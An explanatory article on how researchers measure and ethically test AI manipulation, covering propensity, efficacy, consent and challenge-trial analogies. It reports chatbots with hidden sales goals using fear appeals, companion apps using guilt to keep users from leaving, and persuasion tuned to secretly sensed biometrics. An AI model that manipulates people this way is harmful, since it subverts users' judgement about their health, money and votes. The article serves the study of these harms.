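# Ethical and practical limits on testing AI manipulation in high-stakes settings, and the methods used instead

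## What manipulation and restraint mean, and how they are measured

In AI research, manipulation means influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Developers and regulators test AI systems for it because people now ask chatbots about symptoms, savings and votes, and the company behind the chatbot may have an interest in the answer. Running these tests without hurting anyone is as much a problem of research ethics as of engineering, and how to do it depends on what the tests are meant to measure.

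A company that sells supplements might put a health chatbot on its website and instruct the model to steer visitors towards a monthly subscription to a sleep supplement. A man who does not know about this sales goal tells the chatbot that he has slept badly for a month and has begun to fear for his heart, and asks what to do. The model could give him the evidence for the supplement, along with its side effects and price, and leave the choice to him. Or it could tell him that untreated insomnia kills men of his age and that he should start taking the supplement tonight. Either reply could lead to a sale, but the second may work unusually well on him. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that fearmongering may more easily manipulate a person who is prone to anxiety.

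### Manipulation and other forms of influence

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer; does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information; and is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. Manipulation can bypass conscious evaluation, but it can also work when a person knows he is afraid, if the fear overrides his judgement.

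That definition leaves out intention, which many philosophical accounts include along with secrecy. Whether a language model intends anything is disputed, and a definition based on likely effects lets a tester classify a message without settling the dispute. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2024 definition for a set of experiments at Google DeepMind, but puts the word "deliberately" back. The experiments measure manipulation by counting features of the text, so the word has little effect in practice.

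Deception is the special case of manipulation in which a message plants a false belief. If the model falsely claims that cardiologists recommend the supplement, it deceives the customer. If it makes no false statements but dwells on his fear of dying in his sleep, it manipulates him without deceiving him. Coercion restricts his options by force or threat, as when the company threatens to cancel his appointment unless he buys. The boundary between manipulation and coercion is not always clear. El-Sayed and colleagues leave physical coercion out of their scope but list threats, such as ending the conversation if the user does not comply, among manipulative strategies.

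The two Google DeepMind papers differ on nudging, which means arranging options so that people drift towards one of them, as with a pre-ticked subscription box. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as related to manipulation but distinct from it. El-Sayed and colleagues count changes to the choice environment, including cherry-picking, among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, and hold that these changes carry some inherent harm, more so when they hide the most relevant information. The disagreement affects measurement, because the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues count include appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency, but not omission. A reply that praises the supplement and leaves out its side effects could therefore score zero on their list while fitting El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 account of manipulation quite well.

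Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. They also regard technical arguments in unintelligible terminology as disguised manipulation, since even sound evidence can fail as rational persuasion if the listener cannot follow it.

### Two kinds of harm and two measurements

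Process harm is the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the attempt succeeds. If the frightened customer closes the browser and buys nothing, he has suffered a process harm but perhaps no outcome harm. If the fear sends him to a doctor who finds a treatable condition, the outcome is good but he was still wronged, though other considerations may outweigh that wrong. Rational persuasion can also cause outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a person who develops an eating disorder after an AI system persuades them, with good arguments, to eat more healthily.

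The distinction also matters in law. Akbulut and colleagues summarise Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which is a test of outcomes. Before a system is released, evaluators can inspect its behaviour but not its outcomes. This is one reason the paper also measures process harm.

Each kind of harm has its own proxy measure. *Propensity* is how often a system attempts manipulation under stated conditions. Akbulut and colleagues calculate it by dividing the number of model responses that contain at least one of their eight cues by the total number of model responses in that condition. Propensity is specific to the condition, so the same model has one propensity with a hidden sales goal and another without it.

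*Efficacy* is how much people's beliefs or actions change after the interaction, compared with a control group. If 30 of 100 people choose the supplement after talking to the chatbot, and 20 of 100 choose it after reading a plain leaflet, the odds are 30 to 70 in the first group and 20 to 80 in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, where 1 would mean no difference. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it doesn't distinguish between people the chatbot frightened and people it informed.

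In the Google DeepMind experiments, which had 10,101 participants, the number of manipulative cues in a model's text did not consistently predict its effect on people. A consistent link would have been useful, because counting cues takes few resources and harms nobody. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation over many-turn conversations, also scores attempts and effects separately: it grades each manipulative strategy from 0 to 10, and scores how well the user keeps an independent judgement from 0 to 1. It counts an effect only if the user's understanding, sense of risk or way of deciding changes; softened language or a show of emotion is not enough. The separation is incomplete, because the top band of the strategy scale requires that the user has lost all autonomy, which is itself an effect.

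### Restraint

Restraint means not manipulating when the system is able to and has a goal or instruction that manipulation would serve. A low propensity to manipulate is reassuring only under those conditions. For example, a sales chatbot can show restraint by not frightening users into a purchase, but a chatbot with nothing to sell cannot.

The ability condition rules out systems that are merely bad at manipulation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with strong communication skills that is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks because it has a low tendency to manipulate. A poor score on a persuasion test can therefore reflect either restraint or incompetence.

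Refusing the whole task is a separate case. In *Capability Is Not Propensity*, Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) asked seven models to write for one side in ten invented local disputes, over issues such as a bike-lane redesign or drought restrictions. Another language model graded each answer for manipulation from 1 (lowest) to 5. Claude Haiku scored 1.0 when asked for honest advocacy. When asked to make it sound as though all reasonable people already agreed, it refused or redirected every time and again scored 1.0. It complied with a milder request for the sharpest framing, brief caveats and less room for the other side's concerns, and its score rose to 2.6.

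The score rose under the milder request in all seven models. The exact size of the increases is uncertain because the study used ten synthetic scenarios and its main grader is itself a Claude model, and Shah and colleagues present the work as a pilot. They also point out that a test that uses only blatant requests and scores every refusal as safe cannot show how a model behaves when the request looks ordinary, which is true whatever the exact sizes. They distinguish refusing from redirecting, in which the model drops the manipulative part of a request and helps with the honest part. Redirecting is much closer to restraint because the model still helps with the task.

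Developers can also train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to filter out manipulative messages before they reach the user. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend exploring such classifiers, but note that versions built from few or no examples have proved exploitable. A filter may protect users very well, but it is separate from the model's own restraint because it does not change what the model writes.

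A single count can leave out a lot. In an invented example, four chatbots each hold 100 conversations with worried customers, under the same hidden instruction to sell the supplement. For all four, the count of manipulative messages that reach a customer is zero.

| Chatbot | What it does in the 100 conversations | What a further check finds | Restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repeats the product description, whatever the customer writes | Under an open instruction to frighten customers, it still repeats the description | No, it lacks the ability |
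| B | Declines to discuss supplements | When the instruction is only to "keep side effects short", it sells, and omits a dangerous drug interaction | No, it avoided the task |
| C | Drafts appeals to fear in 40 conversations, and a filter blocks every one | The drafts, read before filtering, contain the attempts | No, the filter did the work |
| D | Explains evidence, side effects and price, then offers the subscription | In a separate test that openly calls for appeals to fear, it writes fluent ones | Yes, as far as these checks go |

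A customer is equally safe with C and D as long as the filter works. Their safety differs when the filter misses an unfamiliar phrasing, or when another company uses the same model without the filter. B is probably the most misleading of the four, because its record looks principled until someone changes the wording.

Even for D, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Finding zero cases in 100 independent conversations is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 conversations in every million. The ability check also shows only that D can write a frightening message, not that the message would change what a frightened man does. On the "reliably succeed" account of capability, D can manipulate only if its messages do change what people do, and testing that requires someone to react to the message, not just an evaluation of the model's output.

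### High stakes and research on people

How serious a test is depends on who is being persuaded and what that person could lose. A setting is high-stakes when a changed belief or decision can seriously or irreversibly damage health, money, safety or political rights. The topic alone does not determine this. A useless sleep supplement costs a healthy customer a few months' subscription, but buying it can delay care for a customer whose palpitations need a cardiologist. El-Sayed and colleagues make a similar point about calorie counting, which helps one person reach a healthy weight but endangers another who is already underweight. They identify political, legal and financial uses as sensitive, along with assistants and companions, and list age, mental health and knowledge of the subject among the factors that affect how easily a person is swayed.

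Research on people comes with its own rules and vocabulary. The American rules rest on HHS's *The Belmont Report* (HHS is the US Department of Health and Human Services), which a national commission wrote in the 1970s and the government published in 1979. It contains three principles:

- *Respect for persons*: researchers must treat people as capable of making their own decisions, and must protect those whose capacity to do so is reduced.
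- *Beneficence*: researchers must not harm participants, and must make the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as they can.
- *Justice*: the burdens and benefits of research must fall fairly, so researchers may not pick people because they are easy to reach or easy to manipulate.

The first principle leads to *informed consent*, a person's voluntary agreement to take part after receiving and understanding the relevant information. The second leads to weighing risks against benefits, and the third governs how participants are chosen.

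An *ethics board* is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. In the United States it is called an institutional review board and is governed by the Common Rule, a federal regulation published in the eCFR as *Protection of Human Subjects*. A board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it. The regulation covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, so it may not cover experiments that a company pays for itself.

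An important question for any study is whether it stays within *minimal risk*. Under the Common Rule, this means that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Research Risks* gives an easy example, a small blood sample from a healthy person. It is harder to decide whose daily life sets the standard. The University of Washington's *Minimal Risk* policy uses the daily life of the general population. If the standard were each participant's own daily life, a study could considerably frighten a man who already lies awake fearing for his heart and still count as minimal risk.

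Testing for manipulation usually requires withholding some information, since people who know about the sales goal will read the chatbot's advice differently. In *authorised deception*, participants agree to take part knowing that researchers are withholding or misrepresenting some facts, a board approves the design, and researchers debrief participants afterwards. In *debriefing*, researchers tell participants what was hidden or false and correct any beliefs that the study induced. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) guidance excludes studies above minimal risk and adds that researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to participate. Knowing that a chatbot was built to frighten him into a purchase would plausibly affect whether the man with the sleepless nights agreed to take part.

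Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in their own experiments, which did participants no real harm but kept them at some distance from real life. That distance reduces *ecological validity*, which is how closely a test resembles the conditions to which its result is applied. A volunteer with a small bonus at stake and an invented supplement to consider faces little risk, but his choices don't show what the same chatbot would do to a frightened patient with a real symptom and a real bank card. Testing the chatbot, with its hidden goal, on that patient would answer the question but expose him to the harm under study. Tests that come closer to real harm can therefore reveal more about a deployed system but are harder to justify.

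## Why researchers may not cause the harm they want to measure

Suppose researchers want to know whether the supplement chatbot damages people's health. The most direct experiment would send half of a group of frightened, sleepless customers to the manipulative version and half to an honest one, then count the heart attacks in each half. No ethics board should approve it, for reasons that form a short argument:

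1. Researchers can observe outcome harm directly only if it occurs.
2. In an experiment that assigns people to manipulation, the researchers are a cause of the harm that follows from it.
3. Researchers may not knowingly cause a participant serious harm that brings that participant no benefit.
4. Serious outcome harm therefore cannot be an *endpoint*, the result that an experiment is designed to count.

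Researchers who run an experiment are responsible for the harm their random assignment causes. This answers the objection to the second premise that the chatbot, or the company that built it, causes the harm while the researchers only watch. The objection does hold for researchers who study the records of customers who found the chatbot on their own. But random assignment makes an experiment convincing because any difference between the groups, beyond what chance explains, must come from the assignment, and the researchers made that assignment. If manipulation produces 20 extra heart attacks, then 20 people would have avoided them had the researchers put everyone in the honest group.

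The third premise has several qualifications. Cancer researchers give patients toxic drugs because the drugs may save those same patients, and a needle prick is a harm but not a serious one. The word "knowingly" is harder to apply, because a researcher can say that she only exposes people to a risk. *The Belmont Report*, published by HHS, partly supports her. It cites the physiologist Claude Bernard's rule against injuring one person to benefit others, but accepts that finding out what is harmful may put people at risk.

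This defence fails when the study's endpoint is the harm itself. Suppose 1% of the honest group will suffer serious harm anyway, and the researchers suspect that manipulation raises the figure to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 2,300 people in each group. If their suspicion is right, about 23 people in the manipulated group will suffer serious harm that they would otherwise have avoided. A smaller study would harm fewer people but would probably miss the difference. Stopping early can prevent only some of the harm, because researchers can't react until harm has appeared.

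Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in human experiments is not defensible, so they measure outcomes that fall short of "significant harm". They give two further reasons: they want to detect many kinds of harm, including minor ones, and small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Both are good reasons to measure small losses, but neither makes a small loss evidence about a grave one. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, similarly excludes self-harm instructions, explicit threats and other high-stakes content. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that discloses manipulation to users, argues that researchers have to study users' experiences of manipulation as they happen, but with prompts that cause no long-term harm.

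The argument does not rule out causing process harm, which Akbulut and colleagues' participants could suffer even if they lost nothing. A separate problem is whether participants can consent to influence that researchers hide from them.

### Three experiments

Whether researchers may run an experiment that could harm people depends mainly on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how vulnerable the participants are, and who else it could affect.

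In the health experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants chose a topic that mattered to them (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and compared two supplements that do not exist. After talking to the model, they could give up some or all of a bonus for a three- to seven-day trial supply. A participant could believe he had lost at most the bonus, and nobody could take the product. A debriefing with a compulsory quiz then corrected the deception. Some risk remains, because someone who chooses sleep may well be sleeping badly, and a frightening claim about insomnia could stay with him after he has forgotten the supplement.

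There is some evidence that small exposures affect what people believe afterwards. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel survey by Clifford and Sullivan in which conspiracy beliefs rose by 3% after people merely answered questions about conspiracy theories. The rise mostly disappeared when the questions also offered another explanation. The supplement experiment is therefore acceptable, provided the debriefing corrects both the model's claims about sleep and the fiction about the product. It poses little danger to other people unless a participant repeats a false claim at home.

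The second experiment would randomise people in suicidal crisis to a companion chatbot, an app sold as a friend or partner, that discourages them from leaving. This behaviour is common. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user of six popular companion apps and say goodbye to each one 200 times. Five of the apps responded with guilt, neediness or similar tactics in 37% of farewells on average. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used them.

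To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Participants could click a button to leave. After a neutral reply, they stayed for 16 seconds on average. The five manipulative replies kept them longer, from an average of 42 seconds when the chatbot said that it existed solely for them and needed them, to 98 seconds when it said that it had one more thing to tell them.

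This experiment is clearly ruled out. For a person in suicidal crisis, even a delay that short could take up the moment when she would have called a friend. She could die, which no debriefing can reverse, and her family would suffer the loss too. The crisis may also weaken the judgement she needs to consent or to close the app.

A milder experiment is a poor replacement for the dangerous one. De Freitas and colleagues expected that guilt would not explain why their participants stayed, because guilt usually arises in close relationships and these conversations were short and happened only once. Their results confirmed this. But someone who has confided in a companion for months may well feel guilty about leaving it, so the milder experiment could miss the mechanism that matters most for such users.

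A third experiment would steer undecided voters a week before an election. None of them would lose money or health, so the harm to each person looks small. Researchers could reverse it only by debriefing voters and correcting their false beliefs before polling day, since votes cannot be changed afterwards. But then they could not observe how the manipulation would have changed the vote. Undecided voters are not a vulnerable group in the usual sense, although anyone is easier to mislead when there is little time to check a claim.

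The main harm of manipulating voters in a study falls on people outside it, because the winner governs everyone. If manipulation changed 3% of votes, steering 10,000 people towards one candidate would give that candidate 300 extra votes, which could decide a council seat. Researchers could instead steer 5,000 people each way, much as Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned the direction of persuasion in their policy experiments. The expected advantage would be zero, and the actual advantage would rarely exceed about 35 votes. This would protect the result fairly well but still mislead thousands of people about a choice that is theirs to make.

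Experiments on voters are possible when the influence is honest. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues in the US, Canada and Poland, in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. This is rational persuasion, so the study does not resolve the question about manipulation. The election case also shows that the third premise is too narrow, because it protects only participants. The limit has to cover non-participants too, since they never had a chance to refuse.

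### Objections

Manipulative systems are already on the market, untested. It may seem odd to forbid a careful researcher from doing to a few hundred people what an app does to millions. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) used similar reasoning to propose deliberately infecting volunteers with the coronavirus. It proposed recruiting people from areas with high transmission, because the study might only hasten an infection they would have caught anyway.

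If people already encounter manipulation, a study may add less risk, which is worthwhile. But Sen and colleagues point out that in regions where a disease is common, the added risk to volunteers can be low while their absolute risk remains high. A researcher also cannot know that a particular person would have met a manipulative message on the night of the study. If that person already uses the app, the researcher can ask to study her records without assigning her to anything. Widespread exposure is a good reason to study real use but a much weaker reason to add to that exposure. Likewise, researchers may not mislead voters just because political campaigns already use AI to text them.

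A second objection is that a study that harms 23 people might lead to rules that protect thousands. In medicine, *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* (Rohrig, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) estimates that deliberately infecting volunteers with tuberculosis could save between 26,400 and 1.1 million lives over ten years by speeding up a vaccine. Even so, the paper treats a good ratio of benefit to risk as necessary but not sufficient. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, is stricter. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*, the wider purposes of research "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants."

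Regulators can also often act without a count of victims. For example, a likelihood of significant harm is enough to trigger the EU's ban. But a regulator who relies on indirect evidence may ban a harmless design or permit a dangerous one, and some of those mistakes will hurt people. Those who object to inducing harm accept this risk because the alternative is for researchers to deliberately injure participants.

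The tuberculosis proposal is also a counterexample of sorts. In a *challenge trial*, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, usually to test a vaccine. *The Future of Flu*, a review of such trials in influenza, notes that volunteers get no direct benefit and that researchers should use the method only if no other could answer the question. Medicine therefore seems to permit what the third premise forbids.

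Medicine limits the harm that challenge trials may cause. Volunteers infected with a diarrhoea-causing strain of *E. coli* can suffer vomiting and fever as well as diarrhoea, so not every trial fits Rohrig and colleagues' view that a challenge trial can ethically use infection, but not disease, as its endpoint. But *Experiences of participants in ETEC controlled human infection model studies*, which describes the *E. coli* trials, notes that researchers use only pathogens whose disease is treatable or passes by itself. Challenge trials are a precedent for making informed volunteers ill for a few days, but not for causing lasting damage.

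How much risk an informed volunteer may accept remains disputed. Rohrig and colleagues estimate that a trial with weakened tuberculosis bacteria would cause two to six deaths per million volunteers, compared with 310 per million living kidney donors. In their view, turning away altruists who understand such a risk is an affront to autonomy. Some of these researchers work at 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for challenge-trial volunteers, but that does not weaken the argument. They also mention that other writers have proposed a ceiling of a 1% risk of death or severe illness.

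A ceiling on risk is useful only if someone can estimate the risk. *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in the pandemic, objected to early coronavirus challenge trials because almost nobody knew the virus's long-term effects, so even researchers who volunteered as subjects would have been "deeply ignorant". Manipulation studies have much the same problem. Tuberculosis researchers have decades of mortality data and a course of antibiotics that cures about 90% of active cases, but nobody knows how much guilt a lonely person can safely be made to feel, or has a treatment that reliably removes the effects.

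Harm from a manipulation study is also harder to contain than an infection from a challenge trial. *Compensation for cures* notes that volunteers in a challenge trial can infect other people unless researchers supervise them adequately. In the coronavirus trials, researchers kept volunteers in quarantine until they tested negative, but researchers have no equivalent way to stop participants in a manipulation study from spreading a false belief.

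The comparison does suggest a way to design safer studies. Researchers could measure a brief change of preference between two invented supplements, which corresponds to the infection, without causing a delayed heart diagnosis, which corresponds to the disease. However, the change of preference may not predict the serious harm. Rohrig and colleagues suggest checking a challenge trial against a field trial of the same vaccine, to see whether protection in one predicts protection in the other. Manipulation researchers cannot run the matching experiment on serious harm, so they would have to make any such check by observing real use.

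### What "social challenge studies" permit

Sen and colleagues ask what the social sciences can learn from these trials. They define a *social challenge study* as research that deliberately exposes individuals or groups to structured risks, such as deception or loss of privacy, to gain knowledge. Their examples include surveys about conspiracy theories, decoy computers that attract hackers, and an experiment in which AI accounts secretly argued with Reddit users. An experiment on AI manipulation fits this definition.

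They permit such studies, even deceptive ones, on conditions. Researchers should try simulations or pilot studies first, use the lowest exposure that still gives a result, watch for effects on other people, and follow participants for long enough to notice delayed harm. Some studies cannot warn or protect people while they are running. For these, Sen and colleagues list six duties:

- justify the deception and anonymity to an oversight board;
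- show that no less harmful way of doing the study exists;
- limit the scope, frequency and emotional weight of the exposure;
- prepare a thorough debriefing where possible, and let participants withdraw their data;
- get approval from the community, such as a forum's moderators, if individual consent is impossible;
- be open about how the study worked and what its limits were.

The idea of a dose is probably Sen and colleagues' most useful contribution. They think showing someone a mild false statement once might not be a major ethical problem, but that repeated, emotionally charged lies would be unethical. Most manipulation experiments fall between these two cases, and Sen and colleagues offer no scale for that range. They present the guidelines as preliminary and call for research on how harm grows with exposure.

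Sen and colleagues' test for alternatives is looser than it first appears. They concede that another method nearly always exists, so they ask whether it would give knowledge of equal validity, scale and realism. A simulated patient will rarely be as realistic as a real one, so a determined researcher could reject every safer method on that ground. A fixed limit on harm would still stop her from running a study that exceeded it. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* (2020) reports Jamrozik and Selgelid's interviews with people involved in medical challenge trials, where limits on participants' risk were among the topics proposed for special rules. Sen and colleagues set no such limit, but ask that benefits outweigh risks for society and online communities.

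The six duties alone would therefore not rule out the experiment on people in suicidal crisis. A team could keep the exposure as small as its research question allowed, satisfy the board and the moderators, and still cause a death. Sen and colleagues separately warn against targeting vulnerable people without justification and oversight, and they intend their framework to add to existing rules. The framework works best for studies that already comply with the ban on serious harm.

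### Equipoise and the comparison of two systems

When doctors randomise patients, they usually rely on *equipoise*, which is real uncertainty among experts about which of the treatments being compared is better for the patient. This uncertainty allows a doctor to let chance choose the treatment without betraying anyone. The choice of comparison treatment also matters. In 2000 the World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki so that researchers should test a new treatment against the best current one (American Medical Association, 2024).

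A deliberately manipulative arm usually fails this test. Researchers may be unsure how much damage appeals to guilt will do without being unsure whether guilt or honesty serves people better. The crisis example fails too, even though keeping a suicidal person in conversation might save her life. A companion could bring the same benefit honestly, by openly asking her to stay and giving her the number of a crisis line.

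A study that fails equipoise can sometimes still go ahead. Malaria challenge trials do, even though nobody thinks that catching malaria is better than not catching it. A manipulative arm must instead meet the conditions for a challenge trial, which are that the harm is small and reversible and that there is no adequate alternative. The supplement experiment can meet these conditions.

A trial comparing two marketed systems may satisfy equipoise. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Replika answered 31% of farewells manipulatively and Character.ai 26.5%. It is unclear which app leaves a lonely adult better off, because the one with slightly worse farewells might be better company the rest of the time. Researchers could reasonably randomise willing adults who were about to download one of them anyway. A trial comparing PolyBuzz (59%) with Flourish (0%) would be harder to justify. For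 people in crisis, uncertainty about which app is better is not enough to justify a trial if ordinary crisis care is better than both, so every participant would need that care.

Such a trial would also be hard to interpret, because two apps differ in many ways and a difference in users' loneliness or sleep after three months might have nothing to do with the farewell messages. A more precise design would take people who already use a manipulative app and switch off the manipulative farewells for a random half of them. This isolates the effect of the farewells without exposing anyone to additional manipulation. If the company runs the study, however, it remains responsible for continuing to manipulate the other half.

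### Leaving out the people most at risk

The easiest way to make any of these studies safer is to recruit only robust people. Rohrig and colleagues recommend young volunteers without relevant illnesses, and put safety ahead of a representative sample. For misinformation surveys, Sen and colleagues suggest screening out people with known risk factors, such as insecure employment. This is hard to reconcile with their view that vulnerability depends more on a person's situation than on group membership. They also admit that nobody has worked out what a "healthy" participant is online. Akbulut and colleagues leave mental health, companionship and the exploitation of vulnerable people for future studies.

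Excluding vulnerable people from a study protects them but can make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose that 1 in 100 adults is in crisis, and that manipulative farewells seriously harm 1 in 20 of those people and nobody else. A sample of 1,161 adults, the size of the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, would include about 12 people in crisis, and researchers would expect less than one case of serious harm. If they screened out people in crisis, they would find none. Among a million users of the same app, about 500 would be seriously harmed.

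Medicine has already made the mistake of excluding vulnerable people from research by default. When the World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki in 2024, critics argued that this practice had left "enormous gaps in medical knowledge", especially about women and children. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) summarises the new rule, under which researchers must weigh the harms of exclusion against the harms of inclusion and give vulnerable participants specific support and protection. The ban on serious harm still applies, but researchers should look for a safe way to include people before deciding to exclude them.

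In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), researchers asked people who face stereotypes about their education to provoke a language model into harmful output. Participants learned beforehand that they might see offensive content about people like themselves, and explicitly agreed to it. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and were ready to end the session, and free counselling was available for a week afterwards. No participant reported sustained distress.

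Researchers could study companion apps in a similar way. People who have recovered from a suicidal crisis could read manipulative farewells, with a warning beforehand and a counsellor in the room, and explain which messages would have kept them from calling for help. Such a study would probably identify some dangerous messages that a study of ordinary adults would miss. It could not measure how often those messages work, because someone who has recovered and been warned is in a very different position from someone who reads the same message without warning during a crisis.

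## Consent when people must not know they are being influenced

Informed consent is difficult to obtain in a manipulation study because a warning may change the reaction that researchers want to measure. If researchers tell a participant with insomnia that a health chatbot may try to frighten him, they will measure its effect on someone who is already suspicious. If they do not tell him, he has not agreed to the most important part of the study.

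This conflict is less serious if people respond to manipulation in much the same way after a warning, because researchers can then warn them. Two experiments from 2026 tested warnings about persuasion, with different results.

### What a warning does to persuasion

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, recruited 1,500 UK adults between 26 and 31 July 2026. Each participant had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after. About a third received no disclosure. Another third saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. The rest saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion, and an order to conceal its goal.

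Without any disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points. With the AI label, it rose by practically the same amount (13.1 points), probably because at least 98% of people in every group could tell they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the instructions cut the rise to 6.3 points.

A warning seems to make less difference when an AI argues against a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a chatbot argue against it with evidence. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the 333 people who had the standard conversation and by 9.1 points in the 132 who learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

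However, this experiment could reliably detect only a large loss. It had an 80% chance of finding a difference of 6 to 7 points, or 53–63% of the whole effect, so it would probably have missed a warning that removed a quarter of the effect. Costello and colleagues' 95% interval, from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5, overlaps with the British interval, a loss of 4.4 to 9.2 points, so the two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Still, Costello and colleagues put the probability that the warned group kept at least half the effect at 97% or more.

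The conspiracy study reuses the design of a 2024 experiment by the same team. The journal *Science* has published a notice about inconsistencies between the manuscript and the analysis for that experiment. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the team's reanalysis gave results of similar size, and the journal is evaluating them.

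The content of the warnings may explain some of the remaining difference. The Americans learned only that the AI would try to persuade them, while the British participants also learned that it had been instructed to hide this, which gave them another reason to distrust it. The topics also differed. People can check a factual claim about a conspiracy whatever the speaker's motive, but their support for a policy also depends on their values and on which facts the speaker mentions. A difference in the use of evidence is a less likely explanation, because both chatbots were instructed to argue with facts.

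Neither study compared warned and unwarned people talking to a chatbot that mainly manipulates. Costello and colleagues tested a version that could not use evidence or reasoning and relied more on stories and appeals to empathy. It reduced belief by only 3.8 points, but they did not test it with a warning. To learn whether they can safely disclose manipulation, researchers need to test the two together. For example, they could have a chatbot use fear to sell an invented supplement and warn a random half of the participants. They also cannot assume that secrecy always makes influence stronger, since *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a much larger shift after one openly persuasive conversation.

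If a warning halves the effect, a study that needs 500 unwarned people would need about 2,000 warned ones, because the number of participants needed rises with the inverse square of the effect. This is expensive but often feasible. The harder problem is that the result would describe warned customers, while the company's real customers get no warning.

Researchers who want to compare the same person before and after disclosure cannot vary the order, because a person who has been told cannot become unaware again. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot in four conversations while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received these readings and had instructions to adapt its tone to them without saying so. No participant knew about this until halfway through.

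While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the readings. After disclosure, the gap was 0.33 points. Tiredness or familiarity could have caused this drop, since the disclosure always came at the same point in the study. The readings were also associated with a 0.57-point shift in participants' opinions towards the chatbot's position, with no clear evidence that disclosure weakened this effect. That result is weak because the study had only 24 participants, but it suggests that a warning can change how people judge a persuader without protecting them from its influence.

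A university ethics committee approved the study, which limited the secret sensing to the first half, avoided personal health and financial decisions, and ended with a debriefing. But the disclosure at the halfway point was partly misleading. The experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their signals, although it had already done so once and would do so in only one of the two remaining conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr avoided the problem of order by giving each person only one version of the disclosure. Their design needs more participants, but it doesn't require anyone to forget what they were told earlier.

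### Between full disclosure and none

In *general forewarning*, researchers tell every participant that a chatbot in the study may try to influence them, but not which chatbot or how. This seems fair to participants, but it can distort the comparison between chatbots even though both groups get the same warning. Suppose that 30% of unwarned people buy a supplement from the manipulative chatbot and 20% buy it from the honest one. If forewarning reduces these figures to 22% and 19%, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to three, and the manipulative chatbot looks almost harmless.

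Authorised deception, in which participants know that researchers are hiding or misstating some facts but not which ones, has some legal standing in the United States. The Common Rule exempts certain brief and harmless behavioural studies with adults from most of its requirements. A study that deceives participants about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they have agreed in advance to be unaware or misled. An experiment that makes a man fear something is wrong with his heart is unlikely to count as harmless, so it would still need a full review.

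Another common method is a cover story. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* describes work by the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene on misinformation research, where participants may be told that a study is about news consumption in general. They accept that some research is impossible without such deception, but hold that people must still know they are in a study and explicitly agree to the use of their data.

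After any of these designs, researchers can ask for consent again. Once the man has learned about the sales goal, he can decide whether they may keep his data. This gives him some control, but he cannot withdraw from an experience he has already had. His decision also doesn't settle whether debriefing reverses the beliefs that the experience induced.

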